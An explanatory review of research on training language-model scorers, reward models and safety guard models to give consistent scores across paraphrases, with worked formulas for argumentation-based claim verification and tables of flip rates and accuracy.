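*reWordBench* also used the reward models to choose the highest-scoring of 64 replies that a language model wrote to each question. Another language model, Llama-3-70B, compared the replies chosen by the penalised and ordinary reward models, and preferred the penalised model's choice in up to 59 percent of cases. The penalised model also did better when the first language model was fine-tuned on the chosen replies and then wrote a single reply.

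Llama-3-70B may favour longer replies, so the comparisons were repeated with pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The penalised model won 58 and 57 percent of pairs in the two comparisons of directly chosen replies, and 52 percent in the comparison of fine-tuned models. With only 100 to 250 pairs in each comparison, 52 percent is not clearly different from an even split.

These comparisons may be biased in another way, because Llama-3-70B also wrote the paraphrases for the training data and the penalised model could have picked up some of its preferences. Human judges would have provided a better test. The researchers also didn't compare the penalised model's choices with those of the model trained on paraphrased copies, so it isn't clear whether choosing better replies requires an explicit penalty.

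### Which score should the wordings agree on?

The consistency loss that Freedman and colleagues use pulls the scores in a paraphrase group towards their mean, but other shared values are possible. Pinneri and Louizos found that this choice can matter a great deal when they trained guard models to give all wordings of a reply the same safety score. Their loss for a group with scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$ is

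$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the shared target. It needs no human labels, because the target comes from the model's own scores.

They tried the mean, the median and a target that depends on how lopsided the scores are. The third target converts each score to log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. It then uses the 25th percentile if a few wordings look much safer than the rest, and the 75th if a few look much less safe. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it uses the 40th percentile, which leans slightly towards "unsafe".

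Suppose four wordings of a reply get safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.90. The mean is 0.41, so a loss that pulls scores toward the mean would raise the three low scores because of one outlier. The lopsided target is the 25th percentile, about 0.24, so it mainly lowers the outlier.

The next table shows how often a verdict flipped when the original score was in the ambiguous middle range, and how accuracy changed on a separate safety benchmark. Accuracy changes are relative, so a rise from 50 to 51 percent is listed as a 2 percent increase.

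| Shared target | Flips, larger models | Flips, smaller models | Accuracy, larger models | Accuracy, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52% | 59% | | |
| Mean | 14% | 3% | −0.7% | −1.3% |
| Median | 31% | 12% | −0.6% | −1.5% |
| Lopsided | 29% | 32% | +2.8% | +2.4% |

The mean gave the fewest flips but lowered accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos think accuracy fell because the mean raised safety scores overall, which biased the models towards calling everything safe. In some cases, none of the original replies still had a confidently unsafe score. This is a partial version of the collapse that Sadanandan and Behzadan saw when their medical model answered "Yes" to everything.

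The base score models have a verdict loss to prevent such drift, and these guard models did not. But the result is a reason to check whether a consistency loss has shifted the average score as well as bringing the scores closer together.

With the lopsided target, the average flip rate fell for all six guard models, for example from 45 to 25 percent for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA Guard 3. These averages weight the unsafe, ambiguous and safe ranges equally, regardless of how many replies each contains, so they don't show what share of all replies would get a different verdict after rewording.

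Some models became very stable without becoming accurate. The smaller ShieldGemma model's average flip rate fell from 35 to 7 percent, but its accuracy rose only from 48 to 49 percent.

Pinneri and Louizos also tested rewordings in four unusual styles, including pirate talk and legal language. The training carried over to these new styles in most cases, but not reliably. Of the 18 flip rates (three ranges for each of six models), 14 fell after training and four rose. For example, the larger Granite Guardian model's flip rate on confidently safe replies rose from 19 to 27 percent. The researchers also warn that their training and test paraphrases may share stylistic habits.

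They found that temperature scaling, which requires no training, can also make some flip rates look better. It divides the log-odds of every score by the same number. With a divisor of 5, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.61. No score crosses 0.5, so every verdict stays the same. Yet for one ShieldGemma model, the flip rate in the ambiguous range fell from 50 to 3 percent, because scaling moved confident scores, which rarely flip, into that range.

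### Consistency penalties and paraphrased data

A model can also learn from paraphrases without a penalty on its scores. In *RoParQ*, the training examples teach a model to restate a multiple-choice question in its own words, write a paraphrase and check that the answer stays the same. The table shows the results for three small models, with consistency scores converted back to the average standard deviation of accuracy across wordings (lower is better).

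| Model | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Deviation before | Deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 73.8% | 68.5% | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | General knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | Maths | 34.4% | 40.5% | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-4B | General knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
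| Qwen3-4B | Maths | 94.2% | 95.1% | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Consistency and accuracy usually improved together, but on maths Llama became more consistent and less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate and slightly less consistent.

The large gains in consistency for Llama are probably exaggerated. The benchmark contains only questions that Llama had reliably answered correctly with some wordings but not others. Some of that inconsistency would have been specific to the original version of the model, so almost any further training could make it look more consistent on these questions. The other two models, which were not used to choose the questions, gained less. The study also didn't include a model fine-tuned on the same questions without paraphrases, so some of the gains may come from training on the questions rather than from the paraphrases.

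Testing whether a consistency penalty helps requires a comparison with training on the same paraphrases without the penalty. *reWordBench* makes this comparison and finds that the penalty helps, mainly with changes other than paraphrasing. The experiment in *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the added data, because it introduced altered copies and a consistency loss together and compared the result with ordinary training. Its largest fall in consistency was also on a dataset where the classifier was right only about 22 percent of the time.

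*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The first trains the model on paraphrased instructions paired with the correct movements. The other adds a penalty for predicting different movements for an instruction and its paraphrase. The figures are success rates over 250 attempts.

| Training | Original instruction | Paraphrase | Paraphrase in an unseen style |
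|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| The same with a consistency penalty | 84.4% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The penalty made no clear difference. The success rate on paraphrases was 2.0 points lower with it (95 percent interval from 7.2 points lower to 3.2 points higher), so a small benefit is still possible. With a tenth of the penalty weight, the success rate was 82.4 percent. The versions with and without the penalty didn't train on exactly the same mix, because the one with the penalty also trained on the original instruction alongside each paraphrase. Li and colleagues also compared the stronger penalty with a version trained on both kinds of instruction about equally often. The success rate on paraphrases was 3.2 points higher with the penalty (81.6 against 78.4 percent), which could easily be chance.

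Most of the gain in stability came before Freedman and colleagues added a consistency loss. They conclude that the paraphrased data was already making the model respond similarly to both wordings. This makes sense, because every paraphrase came with the correct movement, so learning the right answer to each wording also meant learning the same answer to both. The base score model has no correct answers for individual arguments to learn from, so its verdict loss can't replace a consistency loss in this way.

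## Whether more consistent scores give more accurate verdicts

Base score models trained with the consistency and ranking losses gave more stable scores and ordered arguments better. Whether their verdicts are also right more often depends partly on the formula that combines the scores.

### From scores to a verdict

In their main experiments, Freedman and colleagues use a formula named DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate). It combines the supporting arguments into one force and the attacking arguments into another. For $k$ arguments on the same side with base scores $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the force is

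$$F = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k}(1 - x_i)$$

A side with no arguments has a force of zero. Two arguments with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 give a force of $1 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. Each further argument closes part of the remaining gap to 1.

The claim has a base score too, which Freedman and colleagues always set to 0.5. If $v^+$ is the supporting force and $v^-$ the attacking force, the claim's strength is then

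$$\hat{v} = 0.5 + 0.5\,(v^+ - v^-)$$

The cut-offs are at one third and two thirds, so the verdict is "uncertain" unless one force exceeds the other by at least one third.

Suppose the claim about robots and product quality has two supporting arguments and one attacking argument. The first supporting argument is the one about robots' regular movements, whose three wordings scored 0.80, 0.78 and 0.55 in the example at the start. The second scores 0.50, and the attacking argument scores 0.55.

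| Score of the reworded argument | Supporting force | Claim strength | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.900 | 0.675 | True |
| 0.78 | 0.890 | 0.670 | True |
| 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.613 | Uncertain |

Setting the claim's own score to 0.5 makes the verdict depend only on the arguments, but this can lower accuracy. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) built a similar system for judging debates. When they replaced a model's estimate of the claim with 0.5, accuracy fell from 78.4 to 74.8 percent.

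Freedman and colleagues also retrained their Qwen models with a different formula, Quadratic Energy. Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, explains it with a physical metaphor in which supporters push a claim's strength towards 1, attackers push it towards 0 and gravity pulls it back to its starting value. The net push is the sum of the supporters' scores minus the sum of the attackers' scores:

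$$E = \sum_{\text{supporters}} x_i - \sum_{\text{attackers}} x_j$$

For a claim that starts at 0.5, the strength is

$$\hat{v} = 0.5 \pm 0.5\,\frac{E^2}{1 + E^2}$$

with a plus sign if $E$ is positive and a minus sign if it is negative. A "true" verdict requires $E$ to be at least 0.71.

The same scores can produce different verdicts under the DF-QuAD and Quadratic Energy formulas. In an example from *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026), a claim about AI and employment starts at 0.5 and has one attacker at 0.9 and two supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. Its strength is 0.19 with DF-QuAD and 0.37 with Quadratic Energy. With cut-offs at one third and two thirds, the verdict would be "false" under DF-QuAD and "uncertain" under Quadratic Energy.

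### The two test sets

The first test set, TFU, has 750 claims, split almost equally between true, false and uncertain. The true and false claims come from StrategyClaim, which Freedman, Dejl and colleagues adapted from a set of reasoning questions (*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, 2024). The uncertain claims come from a collection of debate topics.

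A scorer could therefore get many TFU verdicts right by recognising that a claim looks like a debate topic and giving both sides similar scores, without weighing the reasons. The training claims have the same weakness, because the uncertain ones also come from a different source than the true and false ones.

AVeriTeC contains 1,746 real-world claims, all labeled by human fact-checkers: 1,190 are false, 334 are true and 222 are uncertain because the evidence conflicts. Freedman and colleagues left out claims with too little evidence. Calling every claim false would be right 68 percent of the time, so they report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct verdicts in each of the three classes. On this measure, calling every claim false scores only 33 percent.

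The system has no access to the fact-checkers' evidence. To judge whether India was privatising all its government schools in August 2020, for example, it has to rely on what the language model learned in training. This probably explains why even the models that answer directly, without arguments, reach a balanced accuracy of only 0.45 to 0.49.

### Accuracy with and without the extra losses

The following scorers are all based on Qwen3-8B. They rated the same arguments, which an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote, so any difference in accuracy comes from the scores. The brackets contain 95 percent confidence intervals.

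| Source of the scores | TFU accuracy | AVeriTeC balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every argument | 0.555 (0.519–0.591) | 0.405 (0.382–0.427) |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted for a percentage | 0.585 (0.549–0.620) | 0.406 (0.381–0.430) |
| Verdict loss, trained on Qwen3-8B's arguments | 0.588 (0.552–0.623) | 0.415 (0.388–0.442) |
| The same, plus consistency and ranking losses | 0.590 (0.553–0.626) | 0.471 (0.442–0.501) |
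| Verdict loss, trained on GPT-5's arguments | 0.677 (0.643–0.712) | 0.460 (0.431–0.488) |
| The same, plus consistency and ranking losses | 0.584 (0.548–0.619) | 0.466 (0.438–0.495) |

The extra losses raised AVeriTeC accuracy by 5.6 percentage points for the scorer trained on Qwen3-8B's arguments and left its TFU accuracy almost unchanged. For the scorer trained on GPT-5's arguments, they hardly changed AVeriTeC accuracy but lowered TFU accuracy by 9.3 points, or about 70 claims. Without the extra losses, this second scorer was the most accurate system on TFU, ahead of a Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to answer directly (0.659).

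Giving every argument a score of 0.5 works surprisingly well on TFU, where guessing would get about a third of the claims right. With constant scores, only the number of arguments on each side matters. If each side has at least two, both forces lie between 0.75 and 1, so the verdict is "uncertain". Much of the system's accuracy therefore comes from how many arguments the model generates for each side, rather than how it scores them.

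Better ordering did not go along with higher accuracy on TFU. Of the five scorers in the table other than the constant one, four are within 0.6 points of each other on TFU, although their rank agreement ranges from 0.525 to 0.944. The fifth is the most accurate and has a rank agreement of 0.709. On AVeriTeC, more consistent scorers tended to be more accurate. Sorting the five by consistency gives the same order as sorting them by accuracy, except that two neighbours are swapped. A random order would match at least this well about once in 24 tries.

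Freedman and colleagues also tested other cut-offs, choosing ones equally far from 0.5 that worked best on the training claims. The large drop in TFU accuracy remained, from 0.678 to 0.576. For the scorer trained on Qwen3-8B's arguments, adding the losses now lowered TFU accuracy from 0.610 to 0.560, instead of leaving it level.

### All twelve comparisons

The runs with Quadratic Energy and with Gemma 4 E4B as the underlying model give eight more comparisons. Each cell shows accuracy without the two extra losses, accuracy with them, and the change in percentage points.

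| Model and formula | Training arguments | TFU | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, DF-QuAD | Qwen3-8B | 0.588 → 0.590 (+0.2) | 0.415 → 0.471 (+5.6) |
| Qwen3-8B, DF-QuAD | GPT-5 | 0.677 → 0.584 (−9.3) | 0.460 → 0.466 (+0.6) |
| Qwen3-8B, Quadratic Energy | Qwen3-8B | 0.568 → 0.611 (+4.3) | 0.464 → 0.445 (−1.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, Quadratic Energy | GPT-5 | 0.681 → 0.680 (−0.1) | 0.445 → 0.458 (+1.3) |
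| Gemma 4 E4B, DF-QuAD | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.517 → 0.492 (−2.5) | 0.404 → 0.391 (−1.3) |
| Gemma 4 E4B, DF-QuAD | GPT-5 | 0.491 → 0.509 (+1.8) | 0.370 → 0.374 (+0.4) |

Accuracy rises in seven comparisons and falls in five, with an average change of −0.1 points. Treating each comparison as one observation gives a rough 95 percent range of 3 points on either side of that average, so the training losses could still modestly raise or lower accuracy on average.

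With Quadratic Energy, the two largest changes, a 9.3-point drop and a 5.6-point gain, become drops of 0.1 and 1.9 points. Changing only the formula moves accuracy by similar amounts. For example, the scorer trained with all the losses on GPT-5's arguments has an accuracy of 0.584 on TFU with DF-QuAD and 0.680 with Quadratic Energy.

Freedman and colleagues measured stability and rank agreement only for the Qwen models with DF-QuAD. The extra losses presumably improved both in the other eight comparisons too, but nobody has checked.

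### How much of this could be chance?

Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the starting values of new weights and the order of the training examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, so repeating the training with other seeds shows how much the results vary. Freedman and colleagues report one result per version and mention no repeats. They calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the test claims, so the intervals reflect how much accuracy depends on the choice of claims but not how much it would vary between training runs.

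Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, measured this variation for a similar method. They used LoRA and a new output layer to train a 400-million-parameter model to recognise unsafe prompts, and repeated the training with 15 seeds. Balanced accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so two runs of the same training would differ by up to 5 points in 95 percent of cases ($1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.8$). Ten of the twelve changes in the table are smaller than this.

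The variation may well be larger for the base score models, which were trained on at most 1,000 claims instead of 29,095 prompts. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance across five seeds of 12.83 on COPA (a standard deviation of 3.6 points) but only 0.07 on QQP. It suggests that some tasks may be much more stable because they have larger datasets or simpler decisions.

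In a more extreme case, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used three different seeds to train a model to reason in Greek, and got accuracies of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent (*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*). If the base score models varied that much between seeds, even a 9.3-point drop could be due to chance.

Repeating the training would be fairly quick. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's formula gives 17 runs of each version for a 90 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference when the standard deviation is 1.8 points. The main training phase takes 10 to 20 minutes per run, so these runs would take about eight and a half hours in total. Freedman and colleagues spent 11 hours training a single argument generator. If results varied as much as in the Greek experiment, though, each version would need about 100 runs.

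### Why better scores may not help

Even if the extra losses reliably improve the scores, verdicts might not improve, for several possible reasons. Freedman and colleagues tested none of these explanations.

**Random effects of wording sometimes turn a wrong verdict into a right one.** Suppose these effects change the verdict on 10 percent of claims, and the verdict without them would be right for 60 percent of those claims. Removing the effects would correct 6 percent of all verdicts and make at most 4 percent wrong. The net gain could be as small as 2 points, which would probably not be detectable from one run of each version.

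**Single arguments often have little influence.** The sensitivity of a claim's strength to a small change in one base score is its gradient, which *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) uses to measure how much an argument influences a claim. With DF-QuAD and a claim that starts at 0.5, the influence of supporter $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{v}}{\partial x_i} = 0.5 \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - x_j)$$

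where $j$ runs over the other supporters. For attackers, the formula is the same with a minus sign. The last column shows how much the claim's strength falls if rewording lowers one supporter's score from 0.80 to 0.55.

| Other supporters | Influence | Fall in claim strength |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| One at 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.038 |
| Two at 0.7 | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| Three at 0.7 | 0.0135 | 0.003 |

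Arguments in the paraphrase data come from claims with about eight arguments each, so many probably have other arguments on the same side. The "uncertain" range covers a third of the scale, and a change of 0.011 or 0.003 will rarely move a claim across a cut-off. Making such scores more consistent would hardly affect the verdicts.

With Quadratic Energy, an argument's influence depends only on the net push $E$, however many other arguments there are, and is about 0.31 at the cut-off. More consistent scores should therefore matter more with this formula than with DF-QuAD when there are many arguments. For the same Qwen models, the average change was slightly better with Quadratic Energy (+0.9 points) than with DF-QuAD (−0.7), but this difference is well within the noise.

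**Strong arguments on both sides cancel out.** Three supporters scored 0.7 each have a combined force of 0.973, as do three attackers with the same scores. Adding a fourth supporter raises the supporting force only to 0.992, so the claim's score stays close to 0.5. Alfano and colleagues criticise DF-QuAD because full-strength arguments on both sides always return the claim to its starting score, however many each side has. *ARGORA* (2026), on another system that combines scored arguments, warns that inflated scores make it harder to distinguish strong cases from weak ones.

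As a result, a "true" verdict requires low scores for the attackers. Their combined force must be at most two thirds, even if the supporting force is 1. If four attackers have equal scores, each score must be 0.24 or less.

The ranking loss could make this harder. If four attackers score 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, they satisfy the margin of 0.1 and have a combined force of 0.50, so a "true" verdict is still possible. If all four scores are 0.1 higher, the force is 0.70 and the claim's strength can't exceed 0.65, so the verdict will be "uncertain" at best, however good the supporting arguments are.

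This would fit the fact that the TFU drop disappears with Quadratic Energy, which has no such limit. But if the extra losses had only moved true and false claims towards the middle, cut-offs closer to 0.5 should have recovered much of the lost accuracy, and the tuned cut-offs didn't. Freedman and colleagues don't report how many true, false and uncertain claims each scorer got right, which would help settle this.

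**The verdict and ranking losses may conflict.** The verdict loss affects each score through the formula, so it has little effect on the scores of arguments with little influence. For a true claim with a strength of 0.6, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the strength has size 0.8. For a supporting argument alongside two others that each score 0.7, DF-QuAD reduces this to $0.8 \times 0.045 = 0.036$. With Quadratic Energy, the influence at this strength is 0.32, so the gradient is 0.26. When a pair misses its margin, the ranking loss gives each of its scores a gradient of 0.17, which is nearly five times the DF-QuAD figure but less than the Quadratic Energy one.

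The ranking loss might therefore override what a DF-QuAD model learns from the verdict loss. On TFU, the scorer trained on GPT-5's arguments was 0.588 accurate after priming and 0.677 after training with the verdict loss, but only 0.584 with all three losses, so it seems to have lost the entire gain. On AVeriTeC, it kept its gain (0.410 after priming and 0.466 with all three losses), so the extra losses didn't always cancel the benefit of the verdict loss.

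The extra losses may also have removed a useful shortcut. A scorer can judge only the claim and give every argument on the same side the same score, but the ranking loss discourages this. If losing the shortcut caused the TFU drop, the scorer may have become better at judging arguments but worse at producing verdicts. The Quadratic Energy result is some evidence against this explanation, because the same shortcut was available there.

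**Training on the ranked lists may teach the scorers the wrong order.** The scorers may have learned a bias from GPT-5, such as favoring confident or detailed wording. The rank agreement figures wouldn't show this, because GPT-5 also wrote the test lists. Random errors alone are a less likely explanation, because the trained scorers reproduced the order of new lists very well.

**A good argument can support a false claim.** The arguments come from a model without access to evidence, and some may be plausible but unfounded. If the model produces a strong argument for a false claim and only weak ones against it, a scorer that rates them all reasonably may still get the verdict wrong. Higher accuracy would then require better arguments or evidence. However, the two systems in which both the argument generator and the scorer were trained did slightly worse on both test sets than the same scorers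 with the original arguments.

Results from other tasks do not settle whether more consistent scores give more accurate verdicts. *reWordBench* found that a reward model trained for consistency chose somewhat better replies, but Oesterheld found only weak correlations between consistency and good judgement.

### Consistency without an accuracy gain

Consistent scores matter for explanation as well as accuracy, because this kind of system presents its scores as the explanation for its verdict. Anyone can recompute the verdict from the arguments and their scores, whereas an ordinary chatbot's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. If an argument scores 0.80 in one wording and 0.55 in another, the arithmetic is still correct, but the explanation depends on a choice of words that has nothing to do with the claim.

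Users may also want to contest a score. The 2024 paper by Freedman and colleagues gives an example in which the system wrongly calls a claim false, largely because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user notices that the argument is fallacious and lowers its score to 0.5, which changes the verdict to "true". The paper also proves that, under DF-QuAD, raising a supporting argument's score can't weaken the claim and raising an attacking argument's score can't strengthen it.

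This guarantee covers only the formula, not the model that produces the scores. In the robot example, a user who thinks the "uncertain" verdict is wrong would have to raise the supporter's score from 0.55 to 0.77. The same user could get a "true" verdict just by submitting the argument in its first wording. People who know which phrasings score well would have an unfair advantage over people who give the same reasons in their own words.

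Some objections are about priorities rather than mistakes. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that must decide how fast to feed a patient. If all the arguments have equal base scores, feeding fast scores slightly higher than feeding slowly under Quadratic Energy (0.505 against 0.500). If the base scores reflect a patient who cares most about safety, feeding slowly scores higher (0.54 against 0.45). If rewording an argument about safety could change its base score as much as the patient's priorities do, the patient would have little control over the decision.

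Consistency alone doesn't make an explanation good. A scorer that gives every supporting argument 0.9 because it already rates the claim as true would be very consistent, but a user would wrongly conclude that the arguments had led to the verdict. Rank agreement gives some protection against this, so the extra losses may make the explanations more informative even where they don't improve the verdicts. That probably wouldn't be worth 70 more wrong verdicts on TFU, but the Quadratic Energy runs suggest that the trade-off may be avoidable.

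How much consistency matters also depends on how much influence users should have. With DF-QuAD, if a user's objection lowers an attacker's score from 0.9 to 0.5 and two other attackers each score 0.7, the claim's strength rises by only 0.018, so the objection will rarely change the verdict. If another attacker scores exactly 1, the objection has no effect. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) notes that Quadratic Energy, unlike DF-QuAD, is strictly monotonic, which means every such change has some effect. But a formula that responds more to users' objections also responds more to score changes caused by arbitrary rewording, so it needs a more consistent scorer.
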